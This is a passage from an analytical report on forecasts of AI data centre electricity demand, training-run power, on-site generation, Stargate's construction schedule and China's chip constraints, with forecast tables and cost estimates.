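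The IEA's projection has barely changed since. It was 950 TWh in April 2026 and 1,000 TWh in November's *World Energy Outlook 2026*, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. The agency lowered its outlook to allow for shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment. To rise from 485 TWh in 2025 to 1,000 TWh in 2030, electricity use would have to grow just under 16% a year, slightly less than the 17% that the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reported for 2025.

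TechRadar's *Power demands at AI data centers set to double by 2030* reports that the IEA expects global data centre capacity to grow from about 120 GW to 240 GW by 2030, with AI accounting for three-quarters of the increase. The 1,000 TWh projection equals an average draw of 114 GW over a year, so the agency assumes that data centres use a little under half their capacity, much as Smith and colleagues do for the United States.

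China Daily's *Data center electricity consumption to nearly quadruple by 2030* (2026) describes an industry report forecasting that China's data centres will use 774 TWh in 2030. Adding Berkeley Lab's 649 TWh for the United States gives 1,423 TWh, over 40% more than the IEA expects for the whole world. Either the IEA's forecast is too low or at least one of the national forecasts is too high.

Utilities and grid operators usually forecast from connection requests, discounting projects that seem unlikely to be built. The size of the discount largely determines the forecast. In Texas, ERCOT's whole queue was about seven times as large as its top tier. Requests can also miss demand, because a data centre that plans to stay off the grid has no reason to apply for a connection.

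SemiAnalysis adds up the capacity of individual buildings, which it tracks partly with satellite images, and checks the total against a forecast of chip demand. The IEA tracks 93 large AI sites in a similar way. Their capacity reached about 17 GW in September 2026, up from less than 2 GW two years earlier, and should reach about 50 GW once construction is complete. Project lists are most reliable two or three years ahead. Beyond that, they leave out sites that nobody has announced yet and include some that developers will abandon.

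EPRI extended past trends. It assumed that AI data centres worldwide had 10 GW of capacity in 2025 and applied different growth rates:

| Basis of the growth rate | Growth per year | AI capacity worldwide in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated growth in chip production | 70% | 140 GW |
| Growth in installed Nvidia compute (2.3 times a year), divided by efficiency gains (1.4) | 64% | 120 GW |
| Growth in the largest cloud companies' investment in 2025 | 40% | 100 GW |
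| Bloomberg Intelligence forecast of that investment | 5% | 60 GW |

EPRI assumed that half of this capacity would be in the United States. The investment rows are based on the assumption that power grows in line with spending. Chips gain performance per dollar about as fast as performance per watt, so a dollar buys roughly the same number of watts each year.

Two of EPRI's inputs are now out of date, including Bloomberg's forecast that yearly investment would reach $525 billion in 2032. The IEA expects five large technology companies to spend more than $700 billion in 2026. At EPRI's ratio of about $37 billion per gigawatt, that would pay for about 19 GW, close to SemiAnalysis's figure of 21 GW for the United States in 2026, although some of the money will go to sites that open later or abroad.

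The starting point was also too low. Growth of 64% a year from Epoch AI's later estimate of about 30 GW at the end of 2025 would give about 360 GW in 2030, three times EPRI's figure.

| Forecast | What it covers | Level or increase by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues | All US data centres | Average draw of 74 GW |
| Asianet Newsable and TechRadar, on the IEA's outlook | All data centres worldwide | Average draw of 114 GW, capacity of about 240 GW |
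| China Daily, on an industry report | All data centres in China | Average draw of 88 GW |
| Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, with steady growth between their two figures | All US data centres | 236 GW of capacity added from 2026 to 2030 |
| EPRI | AI data centres worldwide | Capacity of 60 to 140 GW |

The forecasts from SemiAnalysis and the IEA differ most. SemiAnalysis's figures imply that the United States alone will add about twice as much capacity as the IEA expects the whole world to add. The IEA assumes that shortages will hold construction back, while SemiAnalysis expects on-site power to fill most of the gap that the grid leaves. Adding 236 GW in the United States in five years would require far more on-site power than the roughly 4 GW running in October.

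Converting a forecast of chip numbers to power is one way to check it. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, reported that Epoch AI expected the number of AI chips to rise from about 20 million in August 2026 to about 200 million by the end of 2028. If these were physical chips like those in a GB200 rack, each would need about 2.7 kW of facility power, and 200 million would need about 540 GW. That is more than four times the capacity of all the world's data centres today, so the count is probably in H100-equivalents. The extra 180 million would then need about 100 to 140 GW, if new chips are 1.4 to 2 times as efficient as the GB200. Even this is about as much as the IEA expects data centres of every kind to add by 2030.

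### The largest single training run

A forecast of total capacity does not show how much of it one company can devote to one model. EPRI forecasts the power of the largest run separately, from three growth rates:

growth in power = growth in training compute ÷ (growth in run length × growth in efficiency)

In the past, training compute grew about fourfold a year, while runs lasted 26% longer and chips became 40% more energy-efficient each year. Dividing 4 by 1.26 and 1.4 gives power growth of about 2.3-fold a year, close to the historical rate for large training clusters.

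EPRI expects training runs to lengthen more slowly in future, by 10 to 20% a year. Many recent runs lasted around 100 days. A run of more than 14 or 15 months would make little sense, because a rival could start later with better chips and methods and finish at the same time with a better model. When runs stop getting longer, extra compute has to come from bigger clusters, which need more power.

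The forecast combines this with training compute growing 4.2-fold a year and efficiency improving 33 to 52% a year. EPRI drew many random combinations of these rates and found that power would grow 2.2- to 2.9-fold a year. Starting from about 100 MW in early 2025, the largest training run would need between 1 and 2 GW by 2028 and between 4 and 16 GW by 2030.

The 2028 figure looks achievable, since Colossus 2 already has more than 1.2 GW of IT power. The 2030 range is much less certain. EPRI did not model limits on the power supply, and it warns that companies might accept slower growth in compute instead of building ever larger clusters. Microsoft's Fairwater, the biggest planned site, should reach only about 2.3 GW of IT power in 2028. Larger programmes tend to be spread over several sites. OpenAI's Stargate, for example, should pass 9 GW by 2029 across Abilene and six other US sites, according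 to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*.

The share of the world's chips that one company can gather also limits the size of the largest training run. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that all installed AI chips could perform about 10²² operations a second at their peak. At 30% of that rate, they would perform about 9.5 × 10²⁸ operations in a year, so training Grok 4 took roughly 0.5% of that total.

That share has been rising because training compute for leading models has grown about five times a year, twice as fast as chip sales. If both rates held until 2030, one training run would use about 17% of the world's yearly compute. With EPRI's slower rate of 4.2 times a year, the share would be about 7%. For comparison, OpenAI had less than a tenth of the world's AI power capacity at the end of 2025 and needed much of it to serve users.

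A separate estimate also puts the largest training run at about 7% of all AI compute. EPRI cites a forecast that in 2030 all training runs together will use about five times as much compute as the largest one. Epoch AI says that AI power demand divides roughly equally between training, experiments and serving users. If that split lasts, the largest run would use about one-fifteenth of all AI compute. The split is uncertain, and more use of AI agents could shift it towards serving users.

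Under these assumptions, a 16 GW run lasting 200 days would imply about 130 GW of AI capacity worldwide, and a 4 GW run about 33 GW. The IEA's outlook is consistent with roughly 120 GW of AI capacity in 2030, so most of EPRI's range is compatible with even a cautious forecast of total capacity. Bringing several gigawatts together for one run is harder than reaching the total capacity these runs imply.

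### Spreading one run over 23 sites

A company that cannot get 10 GW in one place might get a few hundred megawatts at each of many sites and link the data centres. In October 2025, Epoch AI worked out a design for this using 23 existing gas plants between Illinois, Pennsylvania and Georgia, whose unused capacity averaged roughly 300 to 800 MW each over the year. Data centres beside the plants would together have 10 GW, enough for about 3.7 million GB200 GPUs. In 100 days, those GPUs could complete a training run of 5 × 10²⁸ operations, about 100 times as many as Grok 4's.

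The design uses data parallelism, in which every site holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of each batch of training text. Each site then calculates a gradient, which shows how to adjust each of the model's parameters (the numbers learned in training). The sites combine their gradients, make the same adjustment to every copy, and start the next batch.

This works only if the exchange takes much less time than the calculation. Epoch AI assumed a model with 72 trillion parameters, trained on 2,000 trillion tokens (pieces of text), with 1.1 billion tokens in each batch. That makes about 1.8 million batches, so each can take about 4.8 seconds for the run to finish in 100 days. Sending 16 bits for every parameter takes about 190 milliseconds over a connection of 6 petabits (6 million gigabits) a second, 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable. Light takes another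 24 milliseconds to travel the 4,800 km ring of fibre. The exchange adds less than 5% to the run, or at most five days.

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Laying 4,800 km of fibre | $290 million |
| Network switches at 23 sites | $120 million |
| Building the data centres | $90 billion |
| Racks of GPUs | $150 billion |

The network would cost about 0.2% of the total. The result depends on the batch size, which Epoch AI extrapolated from experiments on much smaller training runs. If the largest useful batch were ten times smaller, each calculation would take about half a second, and the exchange would slow the run by about 45%. Ten times the bandwidth would reduce the slowdown to about 9%, and at Epoch AI's prices the network would still cost less than $2 billion.

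The plan is weaker on power than on networking. The largest of the 23 plants, Rock Springs in Maryland, produces only 2% of what it could in a year, because it runs only when the grid is short of power. The sites would have to cut their demand at peak times, as in the Duke University study, and some plants might need new air permits to run for more hours. Epoch AI accepts that these plants are unlikely to provide so much capacity and uses them only to show how much power may be available nearby.

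Running sites in step also means that if one site or link goes down, the others have to wait or continue without it. Developers would need construction permits from many local authorities and rights to lay fibre across state lines. A future training method might also need faster communication than distant sites allow, though a single campus could still support it.

Companies have already used simpler versions. Google trained Gemini models across data centres in more than one metropolitan area, and in May 2025 Nvidia tested a similar method with two data centres 1,000 km apart. Nvidia's model had 340 billion parameters, and the one in Epoch AI's design is about 200 times larger. The largest runs may be easier to divide than the design suggests, because much of their compute now goes into reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by practising tasks, and into generating synthetic data.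 Both need less communication between chips than pretraining.

Training over the ordinary internet is much harder. A typical home connection can upload about 60 megabits a second, 100 million times less than the links in the 23-site design. Epoch AI found that such training could work at the scale of leading models and is growing about 20-fold a year. But it thinks developers are unlikely to gather enough chips this decade.

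Epoch AI expects companies to keep building the largest single campuses they can, and to link distant sites mainly for training runs above 10 GW. Even then, each site would probably have between a few hundred megawatts and a few gigawatts. Linking sites would let a developer use smaller grid connections, but the run would still need the same total power.

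## Is power what limits AI growth?

Analysts disagree about whether the United States can supply enough electricity soon enough for the growth in these forecasts. Power limits growth if companies have the chips, money and customers for more computing and lack only the electricity to run it. Some analysts think this is already the case. Others see electricity as a cost and a delay, and think AI companies are rich enough to pay to avoid most of the delay. Some people also doubt the demand forecasts, and if they are right, much of the predicted shortage will never happen.

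### Chips without powered buildings

The best-known evidence that power already limits AI is a November 2025 statement by Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. He said he had no "warm shells" (buildings with power and cooling ready) to plug chips into, so chips could end up sitting in inventory. Thomas, who quotes him, also reports a conversation in which Cully Cavness of Crusoe said the company had bought every turbine it could get and still had racks of GPUs with nothing to plug them into.

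Neither man said how many chips were idle. Late cooling or electrical equipment can also leave a building unready, so Nadella's remark is evidence of a shortage of finished sites, and only partly of a shortage of electricity.

*The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls electricity "the most acutely binding constraint" on American computing capacity, but it states this as a premise and then surveys ways to meet the demand. The IEA is more cautious. It found that physical bottlenecks were slowing data centres in the near term, but these included advanced chips and other computing components as well as turbines, transformers and grid connections.

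Rhodium Group's *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers on US Energy* (2026) models a scenario with high demand from data centres. Few new power plants open by 2030 in that scenario, so existing gas and coal plants, which have spare capacity outside peak hours, run more.

*What's really slowing down the AI buildout*, in Works in Progress, argues that the hard part is getting power through the grid to the places that need it, and that debates about whether to build gas, nuclear or solar plants are a distraction. If that is right, building many more power plants would do little for a developer whose local lines are full.

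### Paying to avoid the wait

In December 2025 Ho, Edelman and colleagues at Epoch AI argued in *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. Ostrovsky (2026) gives the reasoning in *What you need to know about AI energy use*. US generation has been flat for decades largely because demand was flat, so past growth is weak evidence of how fast supply could grow. Energy also costs little compared with the hardware, and a company that can pay for the chips can probably pay for the power. Ostrovsky concludes that the United States will probably keep up with demand from data centres.

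The costs of a single site support this. Colossus 2 cost about $38 billion for each gigawatt of IT power, and an on-site power plant costs about $5 billion. Doubling the price of the plant would raise the total by around 12%. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026), which compares off-grid power supplies across the continental United States, reaches a similar conclusion, as its title indicates.

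Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that getting round the limits on large turbines had proved "far easier than many had feared". Buyers went to makers of fuel cells and engines, such as Bloom Energy, Bergen Engines and the Finnish company Wärtsilä. The developers that Ontiveros's team tracks mostly want on-site power running in 2027 or 2028, while utilities' dates often slip towards 2030.

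Buyers have also lowered their reliability standards. Meta targets 99% availability, rather than the old standard of 99.999%, at many of the AI data centres it builds for itself, and installs no backup generators there. This saves roughly $1 million per megawatt, or about $1 billion on a 1 GW site. Almost no on-site power plant could meet the old standard at an acceptable price.

This argument has two weaknesses. First, most of the evidence is about orders, and at the last count only about 4 GW of on-site power was running, against firm orders for 75 GW. Second, some missing pieces, such as the gas pipeline for Project Jupiter, cannot be bought.

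The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review, is mostly optimistic. It concludes that current efforts can probably support training runs of around 10 GW, and that energy is unlikely to stop compute from growing before 2030. However, its figures show a smaller margin for power than for chips. Present trends lead to a training run with about 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and chip production could support one with 100,000 times. The trend would require 4 to 16 GW of power, so 10 GW would not cover the upper end of that range.

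### Doubts about demand

Sceptics of the demand forecasts point first to the queues for grid connections. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, count more than 1,000 GW of requests from large US users and regard the vast majority as speculative. By their figures, only about 46 GW of the data centres in the Texas queue in April 2026 were real, which is still half the state's record peak demand.

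Efficiency is the other main reason for doubt. S&P Global cites research showing that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in pretraining has halved about every eight months since 2012. Google reported that a text prompt to its Gemini models used 33 times less energy in May 2025 than a year earlier.

So far, developers have spent these savings on better models and more use. At a halving every eight months, the compute needed for a fixed result falls by a factor of 2.8 a year, but the compute behind leading models has grown about fivefold a year. Latitude Media reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek alarmed American AI companies with a model that was cheap to train, but that the alarm faded as training runs kept using more energy. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimated that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce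 them, which is evidence against a glut of computing.

Low forecasts have also held up poorly. In *Power for AI*, Kou and Limandibhratha forecast for the research firm BloombergNEF that US data centre demand would rise from almost 35 GW in 2024 to 78 GW in 2035, or less than 8% a year. SemiAnalysis expects the US to add more than that entire 43 GW increase in 2026 and 2027 alone. Worldwide, data centres' electricity use rose 17% in 2025.

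The sceptics' argument about money is stronger. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that investment by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. In August, after studying Anthropic's expansion, it concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. But if AI revenue disappointed investors, spending could fall well before the country ran out of electricity.

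### Stargate's schedule

Stargate, the $500 billion programme of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, is a useful test because the partners announced dates and outsiders can check them against satellite images. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) reviewed the seven US sites in April 2026. The capacities below cover the whole facility, including cooling.

| Site | Planned capacity | Progress in April 2026 | Expected completion | Power supply |
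|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW | 0.3 GW operating | Late 2026 | On-site gas and grid |
| Shackelford County, Texas (Frontier) | 2 GW | Roof going on the first building | Late 2028 | On-site gas |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico (Project Jupiter) | 2.2 GW | Foundations | Late 2028 | On-site gas |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW | Frame and roof of the first building | Late 2028 | Mostly new plants and storage built by the developer |
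| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 GW | Foundations | Late 2028 | 70% solar, wind and batteries |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 GW | Foundations | Late 2028 | Grid, with added batteries |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 0.3 GW | Some land cleared | Unknown | Probably grid |

Abilene has kept close to this schedule. Epoch AI first estimated its power at 0.6 GW, then halved the figure after Oracle implied that only 200 MW of IT power was running. By November the estimate was 824 MW of IT power, or about 1.15 GW for the facility at a peak PUE of 1.4. OpenAI dropped a plan to expand the site to 2.1 GW, but Microsoft took over the neighbouring 900 MW project, so the industry did not lose that capacity.

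The other announcements look worse. In September 2025, according to w.media's *Stargate announces five new AI data center sites in the US*, Lordstown was on track to operate in 2026, and SoftBank's sites there and in Milam County could reach 1.5 GW within 18 months, or by about March 2027. Seven months later, Epoch AI saw no large data centre under construction at Lordstown and did not expect Milam County to be complete until 21 months after the original target. A lack of electricity probably doesn't explain the lack of construction at Lordstown, since the factory on the site already has a substation. The site is mainly for making servers, and the town has since banned future data centres.

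Power is the cause of the delay at Project Jupiter. Oracle told investors in June that it would hand over capacity in the first half of 2027. Knuhtsen and colleagues moved their estimate of first power to 2029 after FERC opened a full review in May and asked for a pipeline route that avoided state land. The pipeline company replied that there was no workable alternative. It has since given February 2027 as its target, so 2029 is the pessimistic end of the range.

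Project Jupiter makes up nearly a quarter of Stargate's planned capacity. If it is the only site not finished by the end of 2028, the programme would have a little over 7 GW by then. But five sites totalling 8.1 GW are due to finish in the same quarter, and four of them had only foundations or a first building in April.

OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) reports that the company has already surpassed its January 2025 commitment to "securing" 10 GW in the United States by 2029. The commitment covers capacity OpenAI has signed for, and the Stargate sites had 0.3 GW running that month.

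### Were half of the 2026 projects late?

On 1 April 2026 Bloomberg reported that up to half of the US data centres planned for the year might be delayed or cancelled. TechInsights' *Made in China, Fueled by the Gulf* (2026) and many news sites repeated the figure. The estimate came from the research firm Sightline Climate, which expected about 12 GW to open in 2026 but found only about 5 GW under construction.

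Knuhtsen and colleagues think both numbers are wrong. Their satellite images show that the two largest cloud companies alone have more than 5 GW under construction, not counting other developers' projects. They suspect that Sightline mainly follows large public announcements, the kind most likely to be delayed. One example is Data City, a 5 GW campus in Texas whose first 300 MW was due in 2026. Its developer has published nothing since the announcement, and the images show no work on the site.

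In the six months to June, SemiAnalysis changed its forecast for the end of 2026 by about 1% for sites that the big cloud companies build themselves, and by less than 5% for sites they lease from developers. This is good evidence against a collapse in 2026, but weaker evidence that projects are on time, because SemiAnalysis had already moved doubtful projects to 2028 or later. The owners of the sites in this forecast also mostly arranged their power years ago, so any coming power shortage should show up first in sites due in 2027 and 2028.

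The delays that outsiders have documented in detail have several causes:

| Project | Promise | Outcome | Main causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vineland, New Jersey | First 50 MW by September 2025 | Complete in January or February 2026 | Late suppliers, slow installation of cooling |
| Core Scientific sites for CoreWeave, including Denton, Texas | 250 MW by the end of 2025 | Late | Weather, permits, redesign for new Nvidia servers |
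| Lordstown, Ohio | Operating in 2026 | No large construction by April 2026 | Site used mainly as a server factory |
| Project Jupiter, New Mexico | First half of 2027 | Possibly 2029 | Gas pipeline, air permits |

Only Project Jupiter was late from the start because of power. Vineland became a second case when its later stages came to depend on engines without permits. The list is short, and analysts chose the cases because they were instructive, so it can't show how common power delays are nationally. It suggests that power is one of several causes of delay, and that it delays projects by years while the others delay them by months.

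### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasts of total capacity have tended to be right or too low, but developers' dates for particular sites have tended to be too early.

| Forecast | Prediction | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| AI 2027, April 2025 | World AI compute grows tenfold to about 100 million H100-equivalents by December 2027 | About 20 million sold by the end of 2025, close to the required path |
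| EPRI, 2025 | Starts from 10 GW of AI data centres worldwide in 2025 | About 30 GW at the end of the year |
| Anthropic, July 2025 | US AI sector needs at least 50 GW by 2028 | On course if construction forecasts hold |
| Stargate partners, September 2025 | Up to 1.5 GW at two sites by about March 2027 | One due in late 2028, the other barely started |
| Cleanview, mid-2026 | 2.8 to 3.2 GW of on-site power by the end of 2026 | Nearly 4 GW in October |

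AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about very rapid AI progress, projected that the world's AI computing power would grow tenfold between early 2025 and December 2027, or about 2.3 times a year. At that rate, the starting stock of 10 million H100-equivalents would have reached almost 19 million by the end of 2025. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million by then.

The same forecast gives each of the leading companies 15 to 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. OpenAI had 1.7 million at the end of 2025, so it would have to grow 3.4 times a year to reach 20 million. It grew more than fourfold in 2025. But 20 million would need roughly 11 to 15 GW, even with chips 1.4 to 2 times as efficient as Nvidia's GB200, and OpenAI had 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. It also rents capacity outside Stargate, but most Stargate sites are not due until late 2028, so a shortage of powered buildings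 looks more likely than a shortage of chips to keep it below 20 million.

Anthropic's forecast can be checked only roughly. If the United States had half of the world's 30 GW of AI capacity at the end of 2025, it had about 15 GW. SemiAnalysis's forecast implies that the country will add 51 GW of data centres of all kinds in 2026 and 2027. If two-thirds of that is for AI, US AI capacity will be about 49 GW at the end of 2027.

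### On-site power by 2028

The two main forecasts of on-site power are hard to compare because they cover different years. Thomas expects 5 to 13 GW by the end of 2027. The high figure assumes that every project with a signed customer stays on schedule, and the low figure assumes that many have delays like those at Vineland and Project Jupiter. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues pose "40GW+" by 2028 as a question in their title.

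They also expect on-site plants to power well over half of the data centres that open from 2028. With steady growth between their figures for 2026 and 2030, about 42 GW would open in 2028, so on-site power might supply 21 to 30 GW of that year's additions. Adding this to Thomas's range gives:

| On-site power at the end of 2027 | Added in 2028 | Total at the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 GW | 21 to 30 GW | 26 to 35 GW |
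| 13 GW | 21 to 30 GW | 34 to 43 GW |

Reaching 40 GW therefore requires both the best case for 2027 and very large additions in 2028. The result is slightly unfair to SemiAnalysis, because Thomas counts generators and a site needs more generating capacity than it draws. Adding 20% for spare machines would put the 2028 additions at 25 to 36 GW.

Firm equipment orders come to nearly twice the forecast 40 GW, so equipment supply does not rule the forecast out, but problems carrying out the projects could. Besides the Stargate projects, the 2027 total depends on sites like the Monarch campus in West Virginia, where Microsoft and the cloud company Nscale have agreed on 1.35 GW. Monarch would run on more than a thousand Caterpillar engines of about 2 MW each, far more than anyone has operated at one site. A total of 15 to 35 GW by the end of 2028 seems more realistic than 40 GW, and even 15 GW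 would be almost four times what is running now.

### China has the power but not the chips

Power limits AI growth far less in China than in the United States. According to Tech Trenches' *China Built the Grid Under the AI War*, China added 434 GW of wind and solar in 2025, while the United States added 53 GW of large-scale generation and storage. The figures are not strictly comparable, and a gigawatt of solar panels produces far less energy than a gigawatt of gas turbines running all day. In *AI’s Bottleneck Is Power. The US and China Feel It Differently*, ruima cites an estimate by the bank Macquarie that compares each country's AI demand with its own grid. By 2030, AI in China would need power equal to 1 to 5% of what the country added in the past five years, compared with 50 to 70% in the United States.

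Chinese companies cannot legally buy Nvidia's best chips, so they depend heavily on Huawei's. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) and *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) describe two of China's large AI sites, both in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI estimates that Horinger has 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity.

| Site | IT power | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | 946 MW | About 1.2 million | About 1.2 million |
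| VNET Bayin Ulanqab | 221 MW | 123,000 | 557,000 |
| Huawei Horinger | 170 MW | 81,000 | 476,000 |

Colossus 2 gets two to two and a half times as much computing from each watt as the Chinese sites do. The Chinese sites cost about as much per gigawatt to build, so each unit of computing cost roughly $79,000 at Horinger and about $31,000 at Colossus 2. Epoch AI expects Ulanqab to grow to 700 MW by late 2027 with no gain in efficiency.

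The number of chips is a bigger problem for China than their efficiency. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory placed next to the processor, and export controls restrict China's supply. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's lead in computing per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly 3 times to 9 times. Nvidia's total output would therefore be about 200 times Huawei's in 2026 and 100 times in 2028. The Council on Foreign Relations similarly estimates that even a hundredfold increase by 2027 would leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's output.

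Inner Mongolia nevertheless plans to invest 731 billion yuan (roughly $100 billion) in computing. Trivium China (2026) reports that projects in operation account for only 7.5% of that sum, and thinks the plan relies on Chinese chips. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* reports that DeepSeek is preparing a site of about 1 GW in Ulanqab with Huawei chips, and that part of the site could open in late 2027 or early 2028.

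So abundant electricity has not been enough to give China a large share of the world's AI computing. This does not settle whether power limits AI growth in the United States, where companies can get the chips. But a gigawatt of powered buildings holds at least twice as much computing in the United States as in China, so a delay in supplying that gigawatt holds up at least twice as much computing.

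### What a one-year delay does to a compute forecast

In the previous section's forecast, US computing additions roughly double each year, from 1 unit in 2026 to 2.0 in 2027 and 15.4 in 2030. If additions grew at the same pace before 2026, the computing installed before that year adds about one more unit. Total installed computing would then be 2.0 units at the end of 2026, 4.0 a year later and 31.1 at the end of 2030.

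Suppose every site due to open in 2027 or later opens a year late because it has to wait for power. If the owners have already bought the chips, the total at the end of 2030 is 15.7 units, which is what it would have been a year earlier without the delay. If they wait and buy newer chips, each delayed site does 1.4 times as much work, and the total is 21.1 units.

If only a third of the sites slip, then in 2028, for example, 3.3 units open, made up of two-thirds of that year's 3.9 and the delayed third of 2027's 2.0.

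| Sites that slip by a year | Chips | Total at the end of 2027 | Total at the end of 2030 | Shortfall in 2030 | Equivalent delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 4.0 | 31.1 | | |
| A third | Newer | 3.3 | 27.8 | 11% | 2 months |
| A third | Already bought | 3.3 | 25.9 | 16% | 3 months |
| All | Newer | 2.0 | 21.1 | 32% | 7 months |
| All | Already bought | 2.0 | 15.7 | 50% | 12 months |

The last column shows how much later the country would reach the same total. If a third of sites are delayed by a year, the country reaches it only two or three months later, because the other two-thirds keep growing. SemiAnalysis's small revisions for 2026 suggest that fewer than a third of serious projects are being delayed now. But Project Jupiter makes up nearly a quarter of Stargate, so a third is a reasonable pessimistic case for 2028.

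If the same one-third slip happened worldwide, AI 2027's forecast for the end of 2027 would fall from 100 million H100-equivalents to about 81 million. The real loss would probably be smaller, because owners can send chips that lack a powered building to another site or country. Chips sent abroad would still reduce the American total.

A single AI company can also make up for the shortfall by taking a larger share of existing compute. Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI companies do not use most of the world's AI compute, which has let Anthropic and OpenAI grow faster than the total. If US compute were 16% lower than planned, a company with 10% of it would need 12% to stay on its original path. If every site were delayed, it would need up to 20%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an estimate that one company may own between 10 and 40% of the world's data centre AI chips,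 which leaves some room for this. Epoch AI expects that room to shrink within a few years. Once the leading companies hold most of the compute, they can grow only as fast as the world adds chips and the power to run them.
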